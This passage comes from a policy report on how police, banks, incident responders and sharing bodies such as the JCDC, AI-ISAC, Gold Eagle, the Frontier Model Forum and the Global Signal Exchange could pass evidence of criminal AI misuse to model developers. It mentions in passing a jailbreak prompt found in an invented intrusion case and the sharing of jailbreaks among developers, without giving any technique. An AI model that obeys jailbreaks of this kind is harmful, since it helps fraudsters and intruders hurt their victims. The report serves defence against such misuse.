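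Europol, the EU's police agency, works from investigations more than from victims' complaints. The Day After AI's *Europol Warns* describes the agency's 2025 threat assessment as drawing on thousands of investigations that Europol supports each year, and on contributions from member states, private companies and researchers. Investigators' files are a better place to look for a product name than victims' complaint forms. But police choose which cases to investigate, so a developer can't easily use an assessment based on those cases to estimate how common a method is. Europol also may not record product names in a searchable form.

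Banks and other firms keep their own records. Cifas, a British fraud prevention service, runs a National Fraud Database where its members record cases. FinTech Global's *UK fraud hits record high as AI accelerates crime* reports more than 444,000 cases in 2025, up 6% from 2024, with identity fraud and account takeover making up 72%. The count covers all fraud cases, not just those involving AI, although the headline attributes the rise to AI. A 6% rise is compatible with a large increase in AI use, since offenders may have used AI for frauds they would have committed anyway. Banks also report suspicions to the authorities, but most of those reports are secret by law.

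### What practitioners say

Interviews with police and investigators can include cases that victims never recognised as AI-enabled. The main British study is *AI and Serious Online Crime*, a March 2025 report that Burton led for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. According to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, the team spent four months consulting and interviewing people in government, industry and law enforcement in the UK and Europe. The team also used expert workshops and AI-driven simulations, according to Werner's *AI-Driven Crime Escalates in Scale and Sophistication, Warns UK Security Report* (2025).

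The researchers concluded that criminal use of AI was still at an early stage but accelerating substantially, especially in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. They found that British law enforcement lacked the tools to deal with it. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out what police forces lack, because officers are describing their own work. They are less reliable for estimating how many criminals use AI, because officers see the same incomplete evidence as everyone else, and people who agree to be interviewed about AI-enabled crime may have seen more of it than most.

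A survey by Cognyte, a software company, has a similar limitation. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that 55% of the law enforcement agencies surveyed named generative AI chatbots as the main technology criminals used to boost crime, while 38% named deepfake video and audio. The Stack gives no sample size, so I wouldn't put much weight on the percentages. Still, the agencies' ranking is interesting because victims can describe a generated video or cloned voice more easily than a message that a chatbot has polished, so a count based on their reports may make deepfakes look more important than they are.

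Officers can also miss signs of AI use. The *Study on the recruitment of organised crime through AI*, from the EU-funded programme EL PACCTO 2.0, warns that AI is producing tactics that "don't match the patterns law enforcement is trained to recognise". It also describes AI-generated recruitment material as often indistinguishable from legitimate material. If an officer sees nothing odd about a fake job advert, the case file won't mention AI, however good the form is.

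The practitioner workshop that Lawal and Jones summarise produced better descriptions of methods. The Turing Institute's security centre helped to run it, and its examples included romance scammers who used multilingual chatbots to manage several victims at once. A developer could look for that pattern, for instance by checking for a single account that keeps up affectionate conversations in four languages. A national count would show the same cases only as a few more romance frauds with an AI label.

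### The proposed taskforce

The Turing report's main proposal was an AI Crime Taskforce inside the National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads Britain's work against serious and organised crime. According to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025), the Home Office would fund the taskforce, which would sit in the NCA's National Cyber Crime Unit and act as a single point of contact. Police would systematically log the AI tools that criminals misused, and the taskforce would keep these records in a central database. It would also study what was holding criminals back from adopting AI and work with industry to make adoption harder.

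This database would have the product field that the FBI's form seems to lack. If officers in five forces each found the same image generator on a suspect's laptop, the taskforce could notice the pattern and contact the company once, with five examples. At present, each officer might reasonably treat the software as a minor detail of a single case. With a single point of contact, the developer would also know whom to ask for more information.

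The early entries would probably come mainly from seized devices and computer intrusions, which could give developers a distorted picture. Products that leave chat histories on a laptop would appear often, while a voice-cloning service that scammers use only by phone might hardly appear.

The report also recommended a more direct use of police knowledge, in which law enforcement intelligence assessments would systematically inform the testing of AI models, to make them less likely to help with criminal requests. According to UKAuthority, the researchers wanted the NCA to produce these assessments regularly and Britain's AI Security Institute to treat fraud as an immediate priority. The assessments could be useful even without an account name or a proven link to a product. If detectives know the order in which scammers ask for help, a tester can try the same sequence on any model.

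In its reply, the NCA told The Stack that it welcomed the attention and would closely examine the recommendations, but it did not promise a taskforce or a database. It pointed to work already under way, including a strategy that covers both criminals' use of AI and the police's own use of it. Alex Murray, an NCA director and the first national policing lead for AI, oversees the strategy.

Some later work overlaps with the proposal. The AI Security Institute now says it works with serious crime experts inside the British government, whose knowledge directly informs its research on criminal misuse. This is close to the recommendation on testing, and police knowledge could influence safeguards this way if developers act on the institute's results. Report Fraud has improved the collection of victims' reports, but a better count of frauds is not a record of which AI products were misused. In a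 fraud assessment published in March 2026, the National Assessment Centre (2026) judged that the threat had likely grown between 2023 and 2025. The assessment covers fraud as a whole, whereas the Turing researchers had asked for regular assessments of how criminals misuse AI.

Under the UK government's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029*, overall responsibility for fraud, economic crime and cybercrime will move, along with the NCA, to a new National Police Service. A taskforce set up now in the National Cyber Crime Unit could therefore be moved to a different organisation before it has collected much data.

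## Membership and mandates of cyber-security sharing bodies

A record of how a criminal used AI still has to reach the developer. Incident responders have more places to send it than Carol's detective does, because security teams have shared information about attackers for decades.

In another invented case, Priya works for a security firm that a credit union in Oregon hired after a break-in. She finds a malicious program on one of the credit union's servers. It contains an API key, which identifies the provider of an AI model, and a prompt that got the model to write commands it would normally refuse to write. She could email the provider, but the same prompt might work on other companies' models, so she would rather report it once to an organisation that would pass it on to all the providers.

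Whether an organisation can do this depends on whether developers belong to it, what its members share and who sends information to whom. It also has to deal with criminals who misuse a model. An organisation with "AI security" in its name may do nothing about them, because people use "AI threat" for quite different problems. A thief who tricks a bank's own chatbot into revealing customer records has attacked an AI system. A researcher who uses a model to find a flaw in hospital software has found an ordinary software flaw with a new tool. Priya's attacker used a model to commit a crime against somebody else.

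### The JCDC's playbook and exercises

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is a partnership between companies and government, run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA helps defend American civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. In January 2025 it published a playbook on how JCDC partners should work together on AI security incidents.

CISA prepared for the playbook with two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented emergency. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, people from industry, the federal government and other countries took part. The organisers wanted to see how companies would respond to a multi-stage AI incident, what information they could share, and where their response plans fell short. In the second exercise, CISA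 tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and infrastructure companies that were building AI into their operations.

Developers took part in the exercises, and companies and government were meant to share information with each other. But the exercises concerned cyber incidents "involving an AI-enabled system", wording that best fits an organisation whose own AI fails or comes under attack. Priya's case might only just qualify, because the malicious program calls a model while it runs. Carol's clearly would not, because the only computer system involved on her side was a dating site that worked normally.

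A tabletop exercise can show whether people know whom to call, but it isn't evidence that anyone has called since. CISA may also have less capacity for this work than it did when it wrote the playbook. In February 2026 the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive described CISA's workforce as "depleted" and reported that the agency was trying to hire.

### Two organisations called the AI-ISAC

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration promised an information sharing and analysis center for AI (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director. Most existing ISACs serve a single sector, such as water or finance, and the AI-ISAC would be the first organized around a technology.

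By February 2026 the plan had become a draft memo, which Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described to reporters as "pre-decisional", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Andersen knew of no launch date, and officials were still considering several options. The government doesn't appear to have launched the center since, so its membership and rules are still undecided.

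The Action Plan says the center should share information on AI security threats "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". That suggests it would serve power companies and hospitals more than developers. But Cybersecurity Dive expected it to help AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government on their findings. Federal agencies could then warn businesses about threats such as sophisticated phishing and autonomous malware.

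Under that arrangement, criminal misuse would be at least partly in scope, and developers would probably take part. Developers would report what they had seen on their own services, and the government would pass warnings on to companies like the credit union. The problem for Priya is that the description doesn't include the credit union's investigator telling developers what she found, although a center with both groups as members could easily add that.

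A private organisation had already taken the name AI-ISAC. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced the organisation's opening in October 2025, at the Florida headquarters of an association that certifies information-sharing organisations. The opening came more than three months before Andersen said in February that the government wanted to avoid the industry later creating "a separate, parallel group".

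The private AI-ISAC has the most suitable mandate of any organisation described here, because its mission explicitly includes "malicious use of AI". It aims to exchange intelligence between public and private organisations within and across infrastructure sectors. Its launch announcement names an executive director and two webinar speakers who used to work at the Department of Homeland Security, but no developers. If Priya sent it the prompt, she would have no particular reason to think OpenAI or Anthropic would see it. A detective might also reasonably assume from the shared name that an AI-ISAC at the Kennedy Space Center was the government's.

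### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The government moved much faster on software flaws. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave officials 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". They launched it on July 14 as Gold Eagle. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), limits the clearinghouse to software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning for them, check that they are real, and help distribute patches.

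The hurry arose because new AI models can find software flaws in large numbers. Several companies may scan the same program and report the same flaw, and the people who maintain the program can't fix everything at once. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm K&L Gates, explains that Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws found by AI, removes duplicates and decides which are most urgent. It then sends some of them to VINCE, an existing platform where the finder of a flaw, the maker of the software and a neutral coordinator can work out a fix. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has run VINCE since 2020.

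*US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Rozen and Acharya, 2026) reports that the group brings together leading AI developers and providers of essential services, and includes developers of open-source models. Sean Cairncross, the White House's cyber director, didn't say which companies had joined.

If Priya's attacker got in through an unknown flaw in the credit union's software, Gold Eagle would be a sensible place to report it so that the software's maker could fix it. But the prompt and the API key aren't software flaws, so the model's developer would learn nothing about the misuse. The White House (2026) launch statement promised "threat" information as well as advice on fixes, but for "defenders" in government and the private sector. Model developers take part mainly because their models are good at finding flaws.

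In a separate section of the same executive order, Trump directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors in these cases could learn a great deal about how offenders misuse models, especially if they have the offender's laptop. The order includes no request that they share this information with developers, and it doesn't connect their work to the clearinghouse.

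Gold Eagle is still unproven, even on software flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, though they thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. Two weeks after the launch, according to K&L Gates, the government had not published guidance on how companies could participate. Even so, officials went from an order to a working channel that includes developers and infrastructure companies in six weeks, partly because they could build on VINCE. By contrast, the planned AI-ISAC had been under discussion for more than six months when Andersen described the draft memo.

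### The White House task force

In October 2026 Trump announced another organisation, the "Super Intelligence Force". Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, describes its job as coordinating the government's dealings with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups. That remit is broad enough to include crimes like the one at the credit union.

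On November 12, the task force considered ways to encourage companies in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. It also discussed standards for AI developers. Of the government's plans, encouraging these reports comes closest to collecting what victims and their investigators know. If the reports stop at the government, though, they will help officials count attacks and warn other companies, but developers won't be able to use them to change safeguards.

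CISA is the agency with the most experience of collecting incident reports, but *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) notes its absence from public discussions of the task force. The article cites experts who think the group could stumble without CISA when it tries to work with infrastructure operators. A bank that already sends incident reports to CISA might not welcome a second request from an office it has never dealt with.

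### The agreement among developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members include the companies that Priya most wants to reach, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement for them to share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* lists what the agreement covers:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security. Members can share jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.
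- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about the people responsible and technical indicators.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, for instance by helping someone to develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

Priya's prompt is a jailbreak, so it would fit under the first heading. A stolen account might fit under the second, because the thief has gained unauthorised access. If the provider learned of the prompt, it could warn the other members, who could test their own models against it. One good report could therefore be much more useful under the agreement, because information about the method could reach several developers instead of one.

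Most fraud seems to fall outside the agreement. The man who wrote to Carol asked a chatbot to improve his English, which required no jailbreak or stolen account. Romance fraud does enormous harm in total, but the forum's examples of large-scale harm are weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own. Members can still share information about fraud outside the agreement, as OpenAI and Meta did with the romance-baiting network.

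Only member companies can share information under the forum's agreement, so police and outside incident responders can't submit a prompt used in a crime themselves. A member company has to find out about it first. The forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It intends to build further channels to governments and others "as needed", which suggests little urgency, even though its founding mandate already called for secure ways to share information among "companies, governments and relevant stakeholders".

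The forum reports that its members have shared information in all three categories and that this has supported their work on safety and security. This is better evidence than a mandate or an exercise because it concerns information that companies actually exchanged. But the forum is assessing its own work, and it gives no counts and no example of a safeguard a company changed as a result. It also doesn't mention any information from police, banks or incident responders.

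### A national CERT outside the United States

In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over the work of the national CERT in 2016. Companies can report serious incidents to it, and members of the public can forward suspicious emails. If an email links to a fraudulent website, the NCSC can ask the hosting company to take the site down.

This lets a victim reach the company whose service the offender is using without knowing which company it is. A similar service for AI would be very useful to someone like Carol. She could forward Daniel's photographs and messages, and specialists could work out which developers to contact.

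The NCSC doesn't seem to offer such a service publicly. It may well talk to developers in private, but a British investigator with Priya's evidence would have to rely on someone at the NCSC to recognise its value and know whom to call. Descriptions of criminal methods might reach developers indirectly through the AI Security Institute's work with serious crime experts, but this would be a poor route for an account name, which needs to arrive quickly.

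### The mandates compared

| Organisation | Are developers members? | What it shares | Direction | Is criminal misuse of a model in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC | AI companies took part in the second exercise | Information on AI security incidents | Between companies and government | Partly, if an AI-enabled system is involved |
| Government AI-ISAC (planned) | Undecided, but likely | Threats to AI security, possibly phishing and malware | Mainly from AI companies through government to businesses | Probably in part |
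| Private AI-ISAC | None named at launch | Threat intelligence and defensive measures | Between public and private organisations | Yes |
| Gold Eagle | Yes, but officials haven't named them | Software flaws and fixes | From finders through the clearinghouse to software makers | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | Jailbreaks, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | Between developers | Partly, but not most fraud |
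| NCSC (Britain) | No, it is a government agency | Incident reports, suspicious emails, warnings | From victims to the NCSC, then to web hosts and the public | Cybercrime is, but without a known public route to developers |

None of the six bodies clearly has developer members, a mandate that covers criminal misuse, and a way for outside investigators to submit findings. The JCDC is probably Priya's best choice, since she can at least approach CISA, which has worked with AI companies. She would also be wise to email the provider directly.

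### Whether a new organisation would help

People in the industry disagree about whether AI needs its own ISAC. The IT-ISAC, which serves the information technology sector, argues against one in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, pointing out that AI is just one of an attacker's tools. Attackers also use phishing and custom malware, and nobody has proposed a separate ISAC for either. An existing ISAC can look at all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most, whereas an AI-only body would see just one part of an attack.

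The IT-ISAC also notes that the government can already share what it knows about AI-driven threats. The IT-ISAC's members discuss these threats in dedicated forums, and ISACs in different sectors share information through a national council. The IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, because a new ISAC would compete with it for members and attention. But its concern about duplication is fair, and Andersen raised the same concern about the government's plan.

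Some evidence suggests that an existing ISAC can work with a developer. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, to explore how AI can help those governments defend their networks. The announcement doesn't present the pilot as a way to report misuse of OpenAI's models. Still, if a county's security team found a ransomware script that ChatGPT had apparently helped to write, it would now have a contact at OpenAI to ask.

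I think the IT-ISAC's argument works better for defenders than for developers. ISACs traditionally share indicators, such as the internet addresses an attacker uses, so that members can block them. A bank can act on these indicators whether or not the attacker used AI, so it makes sense for a bank to treat AI as one tool among many. But a developer needs to know exactly what the offender asked the model to do. An analyst writing up the credit union's break-in for other banks could easily leave out the prompt, since no bank can use it.

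The planned AI-ISAC might not get reports of AI-enabled crime to model developers either. Critics say it would serve infrastructure operators and leave out developers. Its stated purpose supports that criticism, but AI companies are also expected to use it to exchange information, and the question will stay open until the government publishes the center's rules. Even if developers become members, the center could spend all its time on attacks against AI systems, which are also a serious problem and fit its mandate more easily.

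A new organisation would also need companies to trust it with embarrassing information. The Department of Homeland Security recently set up a council called ANCHOR-CI for discussions with infrastructure companies, but it lacks its predecessor's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Without them, a credit union might hesitate to describe a break-in, even if the details would be useful to a model developer.

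*AI Security Priorities*, the 2026 research agenda that recommends an ISAC for frontier AI, ranks information sharing second in importance but sixth in cost-effectiveness. An organisation can be valuable and still need expensive staff, lawyers and secure systems. Sixth place could still mean good value for money, because rankings don't show how far apart the options are. AI security also includes protecting models from theft and attack, so a high ranking for information sharing in general doesn't show that crime reports deserve the same priority.

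Extending existing arrangements to cover reports of crime would probably be easier than creating new ones. The Frontier Model Forum could accept reports from a few trusted incident responders and pass them to its members under its current rules. CISA could add a case of criminal misuse to its next exercise and include a developer's misuse team. Either change would give Priya somewhere to send her prompt, but would do little for Carol, whose bank and local police don't normally take part in groups that deal with computer intrusions.

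## Membership and mandates of fraud and scam sharing bodies

Carol's bank and the dating site where she met Daniel are more likely to belong to an organisation that shares information about scams. Several of the largest AI developers also belong, but most of them run a search engine, a shop or a social network as well, and often take part for that reason. Such a company could receive thousands of reports about fake shops and adverts without learning that scammers use its image generator.

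### The Industry Accord

Eleven companies signed the *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* (2026) in Vienna on March 16, 2026, at a United Nations summit on fraud. *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (Courington, 2026) lists them as Adobe, Amazon, Google, Levi Strauss, LinkedIn, Match Group, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Pinterest and Target. Six of them (Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) train generative AI models, though OpenAI is the only one whose main business is AI.

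Anthropic, xAI, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs are missing from the list. The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord* notes two other absences, Apple and TikTok, because of the scam traffic in app stores and short videos. Its focus on those two makes sense if the Accord is mainly for platforms where scammers meet victims, but in a case like Carol's, the absence of a voice-cloning company could matter as much.

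The signatories set themselves four goals. Under "prevention", they promise to look for scams and to prohibit them in their terms of use. "Cooperation and collective learning" covers sharing information with each other and the police. "Resilience" means responding quickly when scammers change tactics. "Public awareness" means teaching people to recognise scams and giving users a way to report them.

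The most useful promise for Carol's detective, made under cooperation, is that each company will provide or adopt a process for police to report suspected scams "occurring on the companies' services". If OpenAI has such a process, the detective could use it to report Carol's case. The wording clearly covers a fake seller on a marketplace, but it's not obvious that it covers her case. Daniel deceived Carol on a dating site and used a chatbot only to improve his English. The chatbot's developer could reasonably decide that this was misuse of its service, or that the scam took place somewhere else.

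The signatories discuss AI only as a way to catch scams, for instance through "AI-powered detection systems", and don't mention that scammers use it. None of their commitments concerns what a model should refuse to do, but their promise to prohibit scams would cover chatbots as well as adverts. Privacy Guides' *Big Tech Creates “Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud”* (2026) criticises the accord for giving little technical detail.

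The Accord also has no means of enforcement. Its commitments are voluntary, and companies carry them out "in line with their own policies and practices". It sets no deadlines or penalties, and no outside organisation checks on progress. A signatory that never opened a channel for the police would risk only some bad publicity. A journalist or legislator could quite easily check whether the channels exist by asking all eleven companies where police should send reports and how many have arrived.

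The Accord's signatories promise only to share "best practices and other information" through forums and platforms "like" the Global Signal Exchange, a large database of scam signals. A company could arguably meet that commitment by giving a conference talk. The Next Web describes a stronger commitment, reporting that signatories will feed data into the exchange and draw data from it. Google plans to put more information into the exchange in 2026, according to Courington, and to help write two guides, one on data sharing and one on how companies should refer cases to the police, rather than on reports from the police.

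### How the Global Signal Exchange works

Google and the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a Dutch non-profit, founded the Global Signal Exchange in 2024 with Oxford Information Labs, whose developers manage the exchange's software. The exchange combines data from other organisations and doesn't take reports directly from victims. A member can submit a list of scam websites, the exchange adds related information, and other members retrieve what they need. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Internet’s Top Scambaiter Kitboga Joins Global Signal Exchange* gives a May 2025 total of more than 220 million signals from 29 data providers, including Google and Spamhaus, which tracks sources of spam.

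Anyone with a legitimate interest in online scams, or the ability to act against them, can apply to join the Global Signal Exchange. Contributors control who sees their data, according to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Update on the Global Signal Exchange* (2025). A police force could therefore, in principle, share a set of records only with banks, or only with AI developers.

The exchange started with web addresses and IP addresses, which identify machines on the internet, and the Global Anti-Scam Alliance planned to cover a wider range of abuse after the official launch in January 2025. Public descriptions don't settle whether a record can include the AI tool that a scammer used. The Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence*, which surveys twelve exchanges in the United States, sorts their data into seven types:

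- domains and IP addresses
- phone numbers
- financial account numbers
- transaction details
- email addresses
- cryptocurrency addresses
- identity checks

The Aspen Institute's categories don't include the AI tool or the text of the scammer's messages, but an exchange may hold data that doesn't fit any of them. The Next Web lists AI-generated media among the Global Signal Exchange's signals. If that is right, Carol's photographs might count as signals, although a record of a generated picture wouldn't necessarily identify the tool that made it.

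A developer could make some use of the exchange even without a field for the AI tool. It could compare scammers' email addresses and phone numbers, where the exchange has them, with those its own customers used to sign up. A matching email address reportedly linked one of OpenAI's banned accounts to phishing. Web addresses might help too. Someone who asks a chatbot to write the home page of a fake investment company may well paste in the site's address, and the developer could search its recent records for it. So it probably matters more that developers read the exchange than that it has a field for the AI tool.

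Some model developers are in a position to receive reports through the Global Signal Exchange. Google is a founder, Microsoft has announced that it is joining, and Amazon's *Building a United Front Against Scams* describes Amazon as a recent member. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the partner list in *A global clearing house for real-time sharing of scam and fraud signals*, an undated, unofficial copy of the exchange's home page. Amazon isn't on it either, so the list may be incomplete or out of date.

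OpenAI is connected to the exchange as a launch partner of Scam.org, a website where people can check suspicious messages and find help. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance plans to add a service to the site for victims to report scams, and those reports will go to the exchange. OpenAI could support the site without receiving any of the reports.

A company's membership doesn't guarantee that reports reach the people who investigate misuse of its AI models. Google, for example, began by sharing and using data for Google Shopping. A record of a fake shoe shop is useful to that team, but the people who investigate misuse of Gemini, Google's AI model, work on a different product and may never see the record unless someone at Google forwards it. At Amazon, too, a fraud report might reach only the retail business.

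Police information has started to enter the exchange. GovTech Singapore's *First government agency to join the GSE* (2025) announced that the agency, in partnership with the Singapore Police Force, would exchange signals with more than 30 members from the technology industry. Police information could therefore reach at least one large developer. But the signals concern scam websites, so Google or Microsoft could act on all of them without learning anything about their own models.

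The exchange also plans to give contributors feedback, which Carol's detective would not get from an ordinary email. Slides from the Global Signal Exchange (2025) show trusted users reporting whether they removed a reported item or found it to be a false positive. A developer could mark a banned account as removed. But if it used a report to improve a filter, neither answer would fit, and the contributor wouldn't learn that the report had helped.

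Some evidence suggests that companies act on what they receive. At a March 2025 summit session promoting the exchange, Raul Burgos of Meta said that early signals from Google had supported successful investigations, but the published summary doesn't explain what Meta investigated. The Aspen Institute found that some companies join an exchange, often paying for access, and then don't contribute data or answer requests. It also found no standard way to measure whether exchanges reduce scams.

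### The Threat Disruption Center

In November 2026 the American government announced the Threat Disruption Center, which is meant to stop victims' money from reaching criminal groups abroad. It belongs to the Homeland Security Task Force, a network of more than 30 federal agencies and over 440 state and local partners. *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* (Markovic, 2026) describes tools for sorting victims' complaints and mapping the groups responsible, and a direct line from investigators to companies.

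If Carol had complained after her second transfer, investigators might have found Daniel's phone number in six other complaints and alerted her bank, which could have paused the third payment. The dating site could have closed his profile the same day. Carol would have kept part of her $38,000, and nobody would have needed to identify the models he used.

Greig (2026), in *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime*, quotes officials who want police and companies to share intelligence "in near real-time". They say companies could then, for example, pause payments, take down web domains and ban scammers' social media accounts. Companies would act under their own terms of service, while police pursue investigations and court-authorised seizures.

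A developer could ban a chatbot account under the same arrangement, because it has terms of service too. Officials gave their list only as examples, so it doesn't rule this out, but their description of the problem suggests that they weren't thinking of developers. According to Markovic, the task force lists social media, web hosting, domain services, banking, payments and cryptocurrency as services that criminal groups depend on. It adds that these groups use AI to scale up their operations, but it doesn't list AI companies among those services, even though many scammers use AI services from a company that could cut off their access.

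No report on the center names an AI developer as a participant. The reports name only one partner, TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency and supplies the center's investigation software. Claims Journal's *Trump Administration Unveils Project to Combat Cybercrime* (2026), a Bloomberg story, puts the one-year contract at about $95 million, with more than 60 TRM employees on the project. Other companies may take part without publicity, and the center had only just opened when these reports came out.

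TRM Labs told Greig that the center had so far moved to take down more than 1,600 scam websites, added over 6,600 cryptocurrency addresses to a screening network, and identified 101 new fraud networks to investigate. TRM has an obvious interest in reporting good numbers, and "moved to take down" may include sites that are still online. The results also reflect what a cryptocurrency-tracing company is good at finding, and TRM mentioned no AI accounts among them.

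The 101 networks could be the most valuable part for a developer. A single complaint gives an email address that might lead nowhere, but a file on a network could have dozens of addresses, phone numbers and websites to search for. If one matched a customer, the developer could look for connected accounts. The executive order behind the center seems to allow this sort of cooperation. Corporate Compliance Insights quotes the order's instruction to involve the private sector "as appropriate" and its reference to insights from cybersecurity firms "and other non-federal entities".

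The center could also help record when scammers use AI. TRM's chief executive, Esteban Castaño, told Bloomberg that the company was looking at using AI to sort victims' reports in near real time and find cases where quick action could return money. The same software could pick out complaints that mention a generated photograph or a cloned voice and keep the victim's description with the scammer's contact details, so the FBI's form wouldn't need a new question.

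### Canada, Singapore and Britain

From November 2 to 6, 2026, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) ran Maple Disruption 2.0, an in-person event in Ottawa, through its cybercrime centre and the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre. The Canadian Press' *Collaboration helps cybercrime fighters 'paint full picture,' event participants say* (2026) reports that people from more than 50 organisations took part, including banks, police forces, securities commissions and a large social media firm.

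They disabled email accounts, blocked phone numbers and cryptocurrency addresses, took down websites and stopped suspicious transactions. By the end of the week they had acted on 4,264 reports and recovered $1.06 million. That is about $250 per report, not counting later losses that actions such as blocking a scammer's phone number may prevent.

The speed was probably more important. Daniel Foy, who runs the anti-fraud centre, said investigators normally phone or email and wait days for a reply, but in Ottawa they sometimes got answers within minutes. If a bank found that stolen money had moved to a second bank, staff from both banks could discuss it in another room.

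The Canadian Press names only a few of the organisations, and none of those is an AI developer. A developer's employee could easily have taken part. Police could have shared the addresses of the email accounts they were about to disable, and the employee could have checked whether any belonged to a customer. This would have taken one person five days, and the organisers would have learned how often scammers' email addresses match AI accounts.

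Singapore has made this kind of cooperation permanent. Jorij Abraham, who runs the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, told Amazon that banks, telecom operators, social media companies and police sit together in the country's Anti-Scam Centre and deal with scams as they happen. He didn't list AI developers among them, though a social media company at the centre might also train models.

Less is public about Britain's arrangements. The trade publication AML Intelligence reports that the largest banks, technology companies and telecom groups have pledged to share fraud information in real time. The "technology companies" could include a model developer, but they could just as easily be only companies that host adverts and messages.

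Other countries may copy these schemes. ACAMS (2026), an association for financial crime specialists, calls anti-scam centres "highly effective national responses" in its advice to financial institutions. Governments still choosing members for their centres could include model developers from the start, which would probably be easier than adding them later.

### Do these bodies need AI developers?

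People who run anti-scam schemes have good reasons to concentrate on platforms and banks. Arntz (2026) points out in *US launches center to disrupt scams and warn victims sooner* that scammers depend on legitimate services to reach victims and collect money, which gives those services opportunities to interrupt them. If a bank pauses the payment, the victim keeps her money, whether the scammer used a commercial chatbot, an open-weight model or help from a fluent English speaker.

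AI is also easier to replace than a bank account. A scammer who loses access to one chatbot can create another account or download an open-weight model, and may be working again the same day. To replace a bank account, he usually needs someone else to open the new one, and the bank may freeze the money in the old one.

Markovic quotes Heith Janke, a senior FBI official, who warns that criminals use any delay in answering a victim to launder what they stole. An investigator with only an hour to spare should therefore spend it calling the bank. A sharing group may also take years to start sharing if it tries to collect every kind of data. Participants in discussions that ACAMS summarised wanted to start with a narrow set, such as web addresses, IP addresses and account identifiers, and to run small trials on scams that move from social media to payments.

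These are strong reasons to contact banks first, but not to withhold the same information from a developer afterwards. Police already have the email address, so sending it to one more company would take little work beyond settling what banks and police may legally disclose. A developer may also have evidence that nobody else can see. A bank sees one payment and a dating site sees one profile, but a chatbot account may contain messages to forty victims. For example, OpenAI could read the Cambodian scammers' daily reports on each victim. A developer that searched for Daniel's email address might find people who hadn't yet sent him money, and investigators could warn them.

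The developer would need the address before it deletes its records. Bans can also help even though a scam compound can switch to other tools. If the compound has built its routine around one company's tools, losing fifty accounts at once will probably slow it down for a while.

Leaving developers out also keeps them from learning what investigators know about scammers' methods. Kitboga, a YouTuber who pretends to be a victim to waste scammers' time, has investigated scams for eight years and made more than 10,000 calls to scammers. His company, Seraph Secure, joined the Global Signal Exchange in 2025 and agreed to share a database of thousands of technical support scams. Banks and web hosts can use the database for blocking, but someone testing an AI model would want to know what scammers say first and what they say when the victim hesitates. The Aspen Institute recommends choosing what to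 share by how useful it is for detection, because companies don't always know what other sectors need. If no developers are members, the other members have no developer there to ask.

The benefit of including developers is uncertain because it depends on how many scammers use commercial models and whether they use the same contact details for those accounts and their scams. A trial could give a rough estimate. Suppose an exchange sent a developer 10,000 scammers' email addresses, 60 of them matched customers, and investigators confirmed that 40 of those customers were running scams. Those 40 accounts might lead investigators to several hundred more. If only two addresses matched, the exchange could reasonably leave developers out of its daily sharing and instead send them descriptions of scammers' methods a few times a year.

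The developer would have to check each match before banning anyone, because scammers use stolen identities and some of the email addresses would belong to their victims. At the Ottawa exercise, Octavia Howell of the credit data company Equifax Canada said the worst mistake would be to assume that someone is a fraudster when they aren't. If a bank and a developer worked together, the bank might be able to tell the developer whether the customer was the scammer or the victim.

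## What the law lets police, banks and developers pass on

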